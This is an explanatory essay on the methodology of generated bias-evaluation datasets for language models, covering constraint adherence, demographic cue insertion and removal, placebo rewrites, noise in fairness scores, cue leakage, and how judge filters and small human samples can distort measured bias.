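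The ImPortPrompts specification sets five constraints for every story: cast size, length, banned words, demographic information, and genre and title (counted together). Each character adds four more, a role and three portrayal labels, so a story with one character has 9 constraints and a story with five has 25. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, 63% of one-character stories would be fully correct, but only 28% of five-character stories. Discarding every imperfect story would therefore leave too few stories with large casts.

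Failures are often not independent, so the share of stories that satisfy every constraint can be far from 60%. It would be 95% if all the failures fell in the same stories, and 50% if no story had more than one failure.

Failures can cluster in the same stories for several reasons. Some specifications are hard, such as five characters in five sentences, and a generator that has trouble with one part will probably have trouble with others. A single mistake can also break several rules. If the plot needs a guard, including one may add an extra person, an extra sentence and a "he". Trade-offs between constraints tend to spread failures across different stories. Another sentence might make Victim1's power clear but make the story too long, so the generator meets one constraint by breaking the other. Fewer stories are then fully correct than if failures were independent.

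Benchmarks show how much harder it is for models to follow constraints in combination. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a set of 58 constraints that code can check, because models had become very good at the 25 in an older test, IFEval, but could not follow unfamiliar ones. In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on IFBench. Models have since improved a lot, and Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking with 83.3%, but IFBench prompts contain at most two constraints.

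Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, spread one to three constraints from IFBench over a conversation and required the model's last answer to satisfy them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, getting 48.4% of tasks fully correct, against an average of 25.1%. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. Conversation length made no detectable difference, so the models had trouble combining constraints, not remembering them. Xu and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

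Their results also suggest that failures on different constraints tend to occur together. Most models' success rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one. A model that passes 41% of single-constraint tasks would therefore pass about 14% of three-constraint tasks, compared with 0.41³, or 7%, if failures were independent. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at most eight attempts, which removed the most difficult combinations.

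Test builders are better off counting the stories that meet every constraint, separately for each cast size and length, because multiplying the rates for the individual constraints can give a total that is too high or too low.

### Who counts as a character?

Cast size is measured much less often than length. In *Narrative-UFET*, Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B write stories with two characters, three characters or any number. The stories were most coherent when the prompt set no number, so the researchers dropped the limit. They measured the quality of the stories but not how often the model obeyed the limits. Someone building a bias test may have to accept less coherent stories, because they need to know who is in each one.

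Obedience is hard to measure without a definition of a character. Take this invented story, written to a specification of exactly two:

> Protagonist1 phoned the clinic, where a tired voice said the results were lost. Outside, a crowd had gathered around Antagonist1, who was selling a cure. Protagonist1 remembered a dead parent's warning about such cures and walked on.

| Rule | Who counts | Total |
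|---|---|---|
| Labelled characters only | Protagonist1 and Antagonist1 | 2 |
| Individuals who act or speak during the story | Those two and the voice on the telephone | 3 |
| Every individual mentioned | Those three and the dead parent | 4 |
| Everyone present or mentioned | Those four and the crowd | Unknown |

The story passes under the first rule and fails under the others. If half the stories in a dataset had an extra like the voice on the telephone, a program that counts labels would report 100% adherence, while a strict reader would report 50%.

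A judge model doesn't settle what counts as a character unless its instructions define it. *SEIF* (2026) gives its judge worked examples for the constraint "at least three characters from the story", in which a reply that names Kathy and Sue fails and one that also names John passes. These examples don't show how to count a crowd.

The right rule for counting characters depends on the test question. If the evaluated model only has to judge Protagonist1, an extra character heard only on the telephone does little harm. The extra character does more harm if the question is "who was responsible?", because they are then a possible answer missing from the answer key. The builder also needs to include the rule in the generator's prompt. "Exactly two people act or speak, and the story mentions nobody else" is much clearer than "two characters".

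### Where does a sentence end?

Dialogue causes similar trouble for sentence counts, as in this example: "Stop!" shouted Protagonist1. "The clock is gone. Who took it?" A program that counts full stops, question marks and exclamation marks finds four sentences. A reader who treats "Stop!" as part of the sentence about shouting finds three, and one who treats each speech as a unit finds two. These differences can decide whether a story meets a five-sentence requirement. A simple program can also mistake the full stop in an abbreviation such as "Dr." for the end of a sentence.

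Text around the story can also affect whether the output meets a limit. Zhan and colleagues count everything the model outputs, including headings, and treat anything between two spaces as a word, so "well-known" is one word. Pyatkin and colleagues report both a strict result and a loose one, which allows for removing the first or last line. A story that would otherwise meet the limit could fail the strict check and pass the loose one if it opens with "Here is your story:".

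Published adherence rates can be compared only if the studies counted length the same way. Xiao and colleagues counted sentences with NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit, and another tool might give different totals for stories full of dialogue. Asking the model to put each sentence on its own numbered line avoids most disputes, since a program can count the lines and then delete the numbers. But the model can still put two sentences on one line or join them with a semicolon.

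Even when a model writes the correct number of sentences, the amount of text can vary widely. Five sentences might contain 40 words or 200, so a test builder who wants to control how much text each character gets should also set a word range.

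## How are demographic cues added, varied or kept out?

Before using a story of the right length and with the right characters to test for bias, someone has to add a demographic cue or make sure the story has none. The table shows four ways to do this, using an invented sentence.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a placeholder | "A Black clerk studied the dust" or "A white clerk studied the dust" | The label may stand out or clash with the rest of the text |
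| Changing a name | "Keisha studied the dust" or "Emily studied the dust" | A name also suggests class, age and other traits |
| Rewriting by a language model | "The clerk put down her handbag and studied the dust" | The model may change other details |
| Writing without a cue | "The clerk studied the dust" | A cue may slip in, or the evaluated model may assume a group |

### Filling a placeholder

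In their 2023 study of Claude 2.0, Tamkin and colleagues had their generator list 96 kinds of decision and write a question about each, with placeholders for age, race and gender. "Yes" had to be the better outcome for the person in every question, so that a high chance of "yes" always meant favourable treatment. The researchers rejected 26 of the questions, including any about children, where filling in the age could have produced "a 90-year-old child". The other 70 became the basis of the study's 9,450 questions.

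They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y lists the log odds of a "yes" for each question. X records the person's age, race and gender, and β contains their average effects, which are the discrimination scores. Z records which of the 70 decisions the question is about, u contains each decision's general level and its departures from the average effects, and ε is the remaining error. If the average effect for Black applicants is +0.5 and the departure for visas is −0.2, being Black raises the estimated log odds of getting a visa by 0.3.

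Because every profile appears with every decision, simple averages gave nearly the same results as the regression. The regression had no terms for combinations of race and gender, so it can't show whether Claude treated Black women differently from what the separate effects for Black people and for women would predict. The 9,450 questions do contain the data to check this.

Placeholders control the cue exactly, but the program that fills them doesn't check that the result makes sense. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put six prefixes that stated race and sex in front of 150 medical exam questions. When the program found no age to copy, it used 45. One case therefore began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman" and went on to describe the woman's double vision. The model MedGemma changed its answer to that case under four of the six prefixes.

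Across six models, 20.3% of answers to questions with a prefix differed from the answers to the same questions without one. Some of those differences may come from garbled text, and others from chance, because the models' word choice was partly random. Purkayastha and colleagues accept that their test doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex.

### What a name signals

Economists used names to test employers for bias long before anyone used them to test language models. In a 2004 field experiment that *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under racially suggestive names, and applicants with white-sounding names were called back more often. A name is closer to what a real application contains than a phrase like "a Black male accountant".

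Tamkin and colleagues also replaced explicit mentions of race and gender with names such as "Jalen Washington", but still gave the age as a number. The racial effects shrank, and the one for Black applicants was no longer statistically significant.

One possible reason is that a name alone gave Claude weaker evidence of a person's race. Claude may also have reacted to the explicit label itself. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training meant to counter racism and sexism may have made the model favour some groups in general, and a word like "Black" could trigger that preference more strongly than a name. The names may also have signalled something besides race.

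*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested that third possibility by asking several models what each name in its test suggested. The models always identified the intended race but disagreed about class. One labelled 93% of the Black-coded names lower-status, while Qwen labelled none of them lower-status. No model labelled any white-coded name lower-status. The names also differed in familiarity, and a rare name may affect a judgement for reasons unrelated to race.

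A name test can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one. Suppose a model raises an applicant's log odds by 0.3 for being Black and lowers them by 0.3 for seeming poor. A name that suggests both would leave the log odds unchanged, and the tester would report equal treatment.

Names may also suggest religion, nationality and age, as *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A name can therefore conflict with an age stated in the text. American parents began using the name Jalen widely only in the 1990s, so a 90-year-old Jalen would be unusual, and a model might respond to that mismatch.

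Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name. *What's in a Name?* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4, often gave worse outcomes for names associated with women and Black people, especially Black women, and that a few unusual names did not explain the pattern. But if most of the names associated with Black people also suggest lower social class, averaging over them does not remove the influence of class.

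*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of how models prioritise emergency patients, tests gender and name both together and separately. Its main test changes both. Another changes only the gender, from "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and a third changes only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah, which is also a Black woman's name. If the switch to Aaliyah changes as many decisions as the main test does, gender probably doesn't explain the main test's result. One weakness of the gender-only test is that a man called Keisha is unusual. The study also ran 500 cases twice without changing them, to see how often decisions changed by chance.

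Names may have little effect in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic differences. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), asking for a ranking instead of a rating changed the results in their study about as much as the names did.

The same paper describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' responses in ways that overlapped only partly, and the direction of the bias could depend on the cue. A result obtained with names therefore may not hold for explicit labels or for cues such as a college on a résumé.

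### Rewriting text that has no gap

When a text has no placeholder to fill, as with a finished story or a real comment, a program can swap words already in it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this with "she" and "he" or "black" and "white". The program leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged because the word doesn't describe a person. But it doesn't change names or subtler cues, and it swaps the words for everyone in the text, including people the test isn't about. The paper uses a program instead of a language model partly because of cost and partly because a model could introduce other demographic changes.

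In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues used a language model to remove demographic cues from real online comments. They wanted to test whether toxicity detectors give harmless comments higher toxicity scores because they mention a minority. They gave Google's LaMDA model a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and it returned up to 16 versions. Automatic filters picked the best version, and three of the researchers rated it.

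One study compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 comments about Islam. Two of the methods deleted or replaced words on a list, and the third was Polyjuice, an older rewriting model. A good rewrite had to be fluent, make no reference to Islam, stay as harmless as the original and keep roughly the same meaning.

| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
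| Replacing words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

LaMDA's versions were fluent, but 29% still referred to Islam, enough to spoil a test if no one checks them. Replacing words worked better for this topic. The two methods were about equal on comments about Judaism, transgender people and other sexual minorities, although the researchers tried only 20 replacements per topic. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" doesn't remove the reference to transgender issues, because people rarely say "cisgender" except when discussing them.

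The methods also make different comparisons. Word replacement changed references to Muslims into references to Christians, while LaMDA often removed any mention of religion. The average toxicity score fell by 0.08 with word replacement and by 0.15 with LaMDA, so the apparent bias against Muslims depends partly on what replaces the reference to them.

A rewrite meant to change one demographic cue can accidentally change another. In an example that Fryer and colleagues use to introduce their method, a comment about headscarves becomes one about yarmulkes, and "Muslim woman" becomes "Jewish man". The new comment makes sense, but the rewrite has changed gender as well as religion.

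A rewriting model can also introduce stereotypes. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) changed the gender in a model's internal representation of a biography, then converted the result back into text. The original biography described a male lawyer who handled "a variety of different issues". In one female version, the lawyer practised family law, including child custody. Converting a biography into a representation and back altered the wording even when the researchers left gender unchanged, so they used the texts with unchanged gender as a baseline. Prompting a model to rewrite a text works differently, but it could cause similar unintended changes.

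Smaller edits are less likely to introduce unintended changes. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added only a descriptive word or phrase, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". GPT-5.2 rejected pairs that had other changes or were implausible, such as one with a "child female employee". Two experts checked a tenth of the accepted pairs and approved 93.5% of that sample.

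Fryer and colleagues removed references to minorities but never asked LaMDA to add them, because they feared it would produce toxic text or stereotypes. The ImPortPrompts experiment did the reverse.

### Adding personas to the ImPortPrompts stories

Jaipersaud and colleagues prompted a language model to insert demographic information into their stories. The 19 personas covered disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation, and included "a woman", "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican". Gemini then labelled the intellect, appearance and power of every character in each story, and the researchers compared its accuracy on the altered and original stories.

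For power, accuracy fell by about 6% when the character was a woman but not when the character was a man. It fell for nearly all the other personas too, though it rose slightly for Caucasian and religious characters. The results for intellect and appearance were similar. The error that increased most was labelling a character "neutral" when the correct label was "low".

Jaipersaud and colleagues also compared ways of producing the labels. In the direct method, Gemini chose them after reading the whole story, in some versions after reasoning step by step. In the word-list method, Gemini listed five attributes of the character, either from the whole story or sentence by sentence, and GPT-4 chose the labels from the lists alone. The direct method was more accurate, but its accuracy varied more between personas. The researchers call this a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

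A small difference in accuracy between personas isn't necessarily a good sign. A program that called every character "neutral" would be equally accurate for all personas if they appeared in the same stories, but it would be useless. The word lists may have a similar effect because they discard much of the story. They may also discard the persona, in which case GPT-4 would have no information about the group that could bias its answers.

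### How noise inflates the unfairness score

Jaipersaud and colleagues compute an unfairness score by calculating the variance of accuracy among the personas in each group, such as the five gender personas, and averaging the variances across the five groups. A score of zero means that accuracy is the same for all personas within each group.

Measured accuracies differ by chance even if the true ones are equal, and variance can't be negative, so chance differences push the score up. The study had about 300 texts per demographic category, which presumably means per persona. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 70% for everyone, and the texts for each persona are independent. The variance of a measured accuracy is then

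0.7 × 0.3 / 300 = 0.0007,

or a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. A perfectly fair method would therefore have an average unfairness score of about 0.0007. If the true accuracies differed with a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 0.0009, the average score would be 0.0016. An analyst who took the square root would report a spread of 4 points.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, estimated this kind of noise from repeated runs. With 100 respondents and no change to their profiles, the average effect size was still about 0.09. Testers can subtract such a baseline from their results or reduce the noise by using more texts. With 3,000 texts per persona, the noise in the unfairness score would fall from 0.0007 to 0.00007.

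Noise probably doesn't explain the trade-off. It is greatest at 50% accuracy, so above that level it would make the less accurate methods look less fair, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

But it could explain part of the result for women. Under the same assumptions, the gap between two personas has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a six-point gap between women and men wouldn't be very surprising, especially with 19 personas to compare. The gap would be stronger evidence if every persona appeared in the same 300 stories, because a difficult story would then affect all the personas alike.

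### Why a rewrite needs a placebo

Even a drop in score too large to be chance might not be a reaction to the cue. In the auction-house story, Protagonist1 swept the floors and had to ask before opening a window, which indicates low power. A model told to make Protagonist1 physically disabled might have Protagonist1 ask someone else to open the window because the latch is too high. The request no longer shows a lack of authority, so "neutral" may now be the right label. The answer key still has "low", so Gemini would lose a point for labelling the new text correctly. The researchers saw this type of error increase most, although the increase could have other causes.

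A placebo rewrite helps separate the effect of the cue from the effect of rewriting. The same model inserts a detail with no demographic meaning, such as that Protagonist1 is left-handed, and changes about as many words as it does when adding the cue. Suppose accuracy is 75% on the original stories, 70% after the placebo and 69% after adding "woman". Adding "woman" then lowers accuracy by six points, but that is only one point more than the placebo does.

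Jaipersaud and colleagues report no placebo. Their result for men partly substitutes for one, because if any rewrite caused a six-point drop, the stories about men should have dropped six points too. But the model may have made larger changes for women than for men, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of rewriting itself.

The placebo edit has to be about as large as the real edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the words and word parts in medical cases, 6% of a small Llama model's answers on whether patients could manage at home changed. When they paraphrased 60%, 14% of the answers changed. Switching the gender of a patient described as "28F" takes only one letter, so their matched placebo only changes "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

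Running the same prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for comparing an edit with a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues tested changes of gender and writing style in 24 combinations of edit, task and model. In 14 of these, the edit had a larger effect than repeating the prompt, but 12 of the 14 showed no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase. The paraphrase comparison can still detect a real effect. When the researchers switched a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% to 96% of answers changed, far more than with a paraphrase.

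Yang and colleagues also applied the placebo to Tamkin's 70 decisions, using two Llama 3.1 models. In the larger one, describing the person as Black raised the log odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from a matched paraphrase.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because these tests didn't account for the direction of the change. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log odds by 1 in half the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while the word "Black" raises them by 1 in every decision. The changes are equally large, but the paraphrase has an average effect of zero and "Black" has an average effect of +1, so only "Black" shows a consistent bias. Yang and colleagues do measure direction in their test with biographies, where changing a person from male to female lowered the log odds of "professor" rather than "nurse"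 by about 0.5 but changed hardly any final answers. The Llama result casts doubt on the size of the effects but doesn't show that there is no bias, and it doesn't apply directly to Claude 2.0.

A placebo also can't show whether the evaluated model is responding to the word "woman" or to a handbag that the rewriting model added along with it. To find out, a tester can use a program to swap only the gendered words in each version, so that the woman becomes a man and the man becomes a woman. If the evaluated model is responding to the handbag, it will do so whether the owner is a woman or a man.

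### Writing sentences without gendered words

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tried to write sentences in which only the pronoun indicates gender, such as "We appreciate that she's here" and "We appreciate that he's here". Their framework, UnStereoEval, uses the Pile, a large public collection of training text, to measure how strongly each word is associated with a gender:

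δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. δ is positive when a word is more closely associated with "she" and negative when it is more closely associated with "he". A sentence passes only if the δ of every word in it is within a set distance of zero.

The researchers picked 500 words with scores near zero and asked ChatGPT for sentences containing each word, some with "he" and some with "she". They then produced the version of each sentence with the other pronoun and removed unnatural or gendered pairs. Six readers judged 97% of a sample to be neutral.

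Belem and colleagues then tested 28 models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the new sentences and on older ones that passed the word filter. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Across the test sets, models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. Stricter word limits hardly changed the results for the new sentences.

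Part of the preference may come from how common each pronoun is. The formula for δ cancels out the pronouns' overall frequency, so a score of zero means only that a word is equally typical of text near "he" and "she". If "he" is twice as common in the training text, a model that reproduced those frequencies would still make the "he" sentence twice as probable, and the test would count the model as biased.

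Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models favoured different pronouns. In the shortest new sentences, MPT 30B favoured "she" in a larger share of pairs than "he", by 58 percentage points. Mixtral favoured "he" more often, by 52 points. The models are old and the test measures sentence probabilities, so neither result shows how a current model would treat a job applicant.

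The study does show that removing gendered words doesn't make a model neutral about gender. That matters for ImPortPrompts, which uses stories without cues as its baseline. If Gemini already assumes that "Protagonist1" is a man, adding "man" changes little compared with adding "woman". This could explain why accuracy didn't fall for men.

### How a cue leaks in

Leakage, or demographic information in a text meant to contain none, can begin with the prompt. ImPortPrompts titles such as "The Misadventures of Tom" and "The Renaissance Man" suggest that the story is about a man. The name Tom may then appear in the story, or the plot may reflect the generator's associations with it, and a search for "he" and "she" would not detect either.

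The leak can then distort the persona experiment. The rewriting model has little to change to make Tom a man, but to make Tom a woman it has to rename the character or leave a contradiction. The "woman" version is therefore either more heavily edited or more confusing. If titles are equally common, about 40 of the 2,000 stories are about Tom. Even if Gemini got all 40 right before the change and wrong after it, accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, so this title alone can't explain the drop for women.

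Demographic cues can leak in ways that are much harder to spot than a name in a title. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence from nine models that ordinary prose in résumés can reveal a person's group even after identifying details have been removed. It also cites a study in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions.

A model can help check for leaks by predicting each character's group from the finished story. If it predicts "man" for every story, that is probably its default answer. If it predicts "man" for the stories about Tom and gives mixed answers for the rest, the title has leaked into the text.

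## What do automated checks and human readers catch?

Leaked cues are one of many faults that can spoil a generated test set. Builders usually generate more texts than they need and discard the bad ones in stages, starting with the check that takes the least effort. They run scripts first, then use judge models, and finally have people read a sample.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a pipeline of this kind on exam questions. Language models wrote 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Scripts checked the format, and a judge model looked for questions that were ambiguous, badly posed or paired with the wrong answer. The checks removed 11% of the questions. Among the six models that wrote questions on every subject, the share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next.

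A script with a word list can find every listed word but misses indirect cues. If Victim1 in the auction-house story broke a fast at sunset, the story would suggest a religion without naming one. Scripts also can't detect nonsense. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to turn ordinary sentences into statements with different degrees of gender bias. In about 40% of the early results, adding bias made the statement illogical. One statement explained that an item was in bubble wrap "because the woman had delicate hands". The researchers noticed the problem by reading the results, then changed the starting sentences and the examples in the prompt.

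Judge models can catch such faults, but they also reject good texts. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that generates medical training data, a clinician accepted 50 of the 60 items they read. The paper reports that a screen based on Gemini 3.6 Flash would have passed only 33 of those 50, and one based on Gemma 4 would have passed 39.

Asking the same judge several times helps less than it seems to. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that repeated ratings of the same item were strongly correlated in all seven open models it covers. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of texts. If its errors were independent across votes, a majority of five votes would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If it makes the same errors every time, the majority is still wrong about 10% of the time.

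### How the ImPortPrompts stories were checked

Jaipersaud and colleagues ran scripts on every story to check its length and number of labelled characters, and to search for the banned words and demographic terms.

The paper describes most of the stories as having between 5 and 30 sentences, although the longest setting was 20. The length check may have allowed some excess or split sentences differently, or the published plot may exaggerate the range through smoothing.

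People then read a random 100 of the 2,000 stories. For each character, they recorded whether the character fulfilled the assigned role, whether the text portrayed their intellect, appearance and power as low, neutral or high, and whether it contained demographic information. For the role question, readers saw the assigned role and answered yes or no, which made it easy to agree. The portrayal questions were better because readers had to choose a label. With an average of three characters per story and three traits each, 100 stories would give about 900 labels to compare with the assigned ones.

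Jaipersaud and colleagues don't publish that comparison, a failure rate, or how often readers agreed. They judge qualitatively that the stories adhered strongly to their genres, roles and portrayals and leaked very little demographic information. They also mention some borderline portrayals, such as a "charismatic wedding planner" who was supposed to have high power. "Charismatic" comes close to stating the trait outright, but the word-list check missed it because it isn't one of the banned words.

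### What a clean sample of 100 would show

Suppose the readers had found nothing wrong with any of the 100 stories. If p is the share of faulty stories in the whole dataset, the chance of drawing 100 good ones is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

Even if people found no faults, the failure rate could therefore still be almost 3%, or about 60 faulty stories in 2,000. Dividing 3 by the number of texts in a fault-free sample gives approximately this upper bound. To lower the bound to 1%, people would have to read about 300 stories without finding a fault. If they found three faulty stories in 100, the bound would rise to between 7% and 8%, or about 150 of the 2,000 stories.

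The calculation assumes that readers notice every fault. If they notice only 70% of leaks, the leakage rate could still be about 4% even when they find none in a sample of 100.

It also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If the five cast sizes are equally common, a sample of 100 contains about 20 stories with five characters, which are the hardest to get right. Finding no faults in those 20 leaves an upper bound of 14% on the fault rate for five-character stories. Faults that come from a single title are even easier to miss. With 50 equally common titles, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes no story called "The Misadventures of Tom". Every story with that title could then reveal that Tom is a man, and no reader would see it. Builders can avoid this by sampling each cast size separately and reading extra stories with risky titles.

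### 405 ratings of 29 templates

Tamkin and colleagues had far fewer texts to check, and they read all 96 of their templates. Besides the templates about children, they rejected any in which "yes" wasn't clearly good for a particular person, such as a question about whether the government should issue a weather warning. They also rejected borderline cases, which left 70.

Paid raters then assessed filled-in questions. Their agreement that a question was well written, sensible and free of formatting errors averaged 4.76 out of 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Their agreement that "yes" was the better outcome for the person averaged 4.83.

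The study collected 405 ratings, three for each of 135 questions, but those questions come from only 29 templates. A flaw in a template affects every question made from it, so the number of templates matters more than the number of ratings. Even if those 29 were chosen at random and all were sound, up to 5 of the 70 templates could be flawed, at 95% confidence. Treating the 405 ratings as independent would wrongly put the upper limit on the flaw rate below 1%. The researchers also read every template themselves, so this is less worrying than it would be for ImPortPrompts.

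High ratings for clarity also don't show whether a difference in the answers comes from the applicant's race or from the wording.

### Valid questions can be too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested whether generated texts that follow instructions also work as well as human-written ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of parts of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what follows from a negated statement, and DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts in a passage. Both tests also include small edits to a passage or question. In one CondaQA passage, a fire spares a man's guitar, but in the edited version the fire destroys it too. A model that understands both versions should change its answer when asked whether he could still play the guitar.

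The researchers first tried the instructions given to the human writers of the original tests. Only 25% of the resulting CondaQA questions were valid, meaning that they followed the test's guidelines. A new prompt raised this to 37.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo write eight questions for each passage and used further model calls to check each requirement separately, such as whether the question was about the negated statement. The first question to pass every check went into the dataset. These filters raised validity to 68.7%, and adding a filter to remove questions that repeated the negation raised it to 81.2%.

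For DROP, new filters and examples of nine kinds of numerical reasoning raised validity from 25% to 100%. Similar examples lowered validity for CondaQA from 81.2% to 37.5%, so the researchers left them out.

One of the researchers had judged only 16 questions at each of these steps. In larger samples, validity fell to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. Such a decline is expected, because the prompt that scores best on a small sample often does so partly by luck. Even if all 16 questions are valid, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 17%. Validity varied more between types of edit than between datasets. In the larger samples, 98.2% of the edits that removed a negation were valid, but only 65% of those that added a reasoning step to a DROP question were.

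Gill and colleagues next asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare generated questions and edits with human ones, unlabeled and in random order, and judge which better met the guidelines. For CondaQA paraphrases, they preferred the generated version 32.3% of the time and the human one 19.3%, and judged the rest ties. For edits that added a reasoning step, they preferred the human version, by 34.4% to 18.8%. Other results were closer.

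The generated versions won every comparison when the analysis included only generated items that both the participant and one of the study's authors considered valid. But this filter removes bad generated items without removing bad human-written ones, which gives the generated versions an advantage. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simpler and stuck closely to the guidelines, while human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely.

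To compare difficulty, the researchers used only generated questions that one author considered valid. They paid people on the crowd-work site Prolific to answer them, and kept the questions on which at least two of three people agreed. They then tested five models on the human and generated versions. Each table cell gives the score on the human version, then the score on the generated one. A CondaQA set counts as correct if the model answers the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. A DROP pair consists of a question and its edited version.

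| Model | CondaQA questions | CondaQA sets | DROP questions | DROP pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |

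Every model, including those unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo, scored higher on the generated questions, with Llama on the CondaQA sets the only clear exception in the table. The difference was largest for DROP, at 17 to 24 points.

The gap for DROP may come more from the human questions in the sample than from the generated text. When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions from the original test, it scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated version. The sample of human questions in the table was therefore unusually hard. DROP's human questions had to be ones that an older model couldn't answer, a condition Gill and colleagues didn't impose on GPT-4 Turbo. They may also have removed some of the harder generated questions by keeping only those with an agreed answer.

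The rankings also changed, but this evidence is weaker. On the CondaQA sets, Llama fell from first place on the human version to last on the generated one. There were only 44 generated sets, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. When the researchers asked about each passage in a separate chat, Llama scored about 28% and 27% on the two versions, and o3-mini came first on both. GPT-4o still rose from last place to third. On DROP questions, the models ranked in the same order on both versions.

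Even so, the study shows that ratings of validity and quality are a poor measure of difficulty. Ratings from judge models may have the same limitation. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two judge models ranked generated mathematics and physics problems above human-written ones from a very difficult exam on qualities such as clarity and depth of reasoning.

Difficulty matters for bias tests too. If a story makes it obvious that a character is clever, a model may label the character correctly regardless of gender. A model that relies on stereotypes only when the evidence is weak would then appear unbiased.

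### How a filter can create or hide a gap

Filters change what a dataset contains as well as its quality. In *BenchBench*, 96% of the easiest questions passed the checks, compared with 80% of the hardest. Some of the hard questions were probably flawed, but the filtered test is still easier than the one the models wrote.

This becomes a problem for a bias test when the filter affects groups differently. Suppose a builder has 1,000 stories about men and 1,000 about women. Each set has 700 easy stories and 300 hard ones. The evaluated model labels 90% of the easy stories and 50% of the hard ones correctly, so its accuracy is 78% for both groups. A judge model then passes 90% of the men's stories and 70% of the women's, rejecting only hard ones.

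| | Men's stories | Women's stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model, before the filter | 78% | 78% | 0 points |
| Unbiased model, after the filter | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Biased model, before the filter | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
| Biased model, after the filter | 81% | 81% | 0 points |

The men's set still has 200 hard stories, while the women's has none, so an unbiased model seems to do better on women's stories. In the last two rows, the model is nine points less accurate on women's stories, both easy and hard, but the same filter makes the measured gap disappear.

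Unequal pass rates distort average accuracy only when the rejected stories differ from the rest in a way that affects the score. If the judge had rejected stories at random within each group, the women's set would be smaller but its average accuracy would stay the same.

An automated filter could easily discard more stories about one group than another. Fryer and colleagues found that comments about Muslims got lower toxicity scores once a rewrite replaced or removed the reference to them, so a toxicity filter might discard more stories about a minority. A judge model that looks for implausible stories might reject stories about a female auction-house owner more often than stories about a male one. That would remove stories that contradict a stereotype, which are often the most useful for detecting bias.

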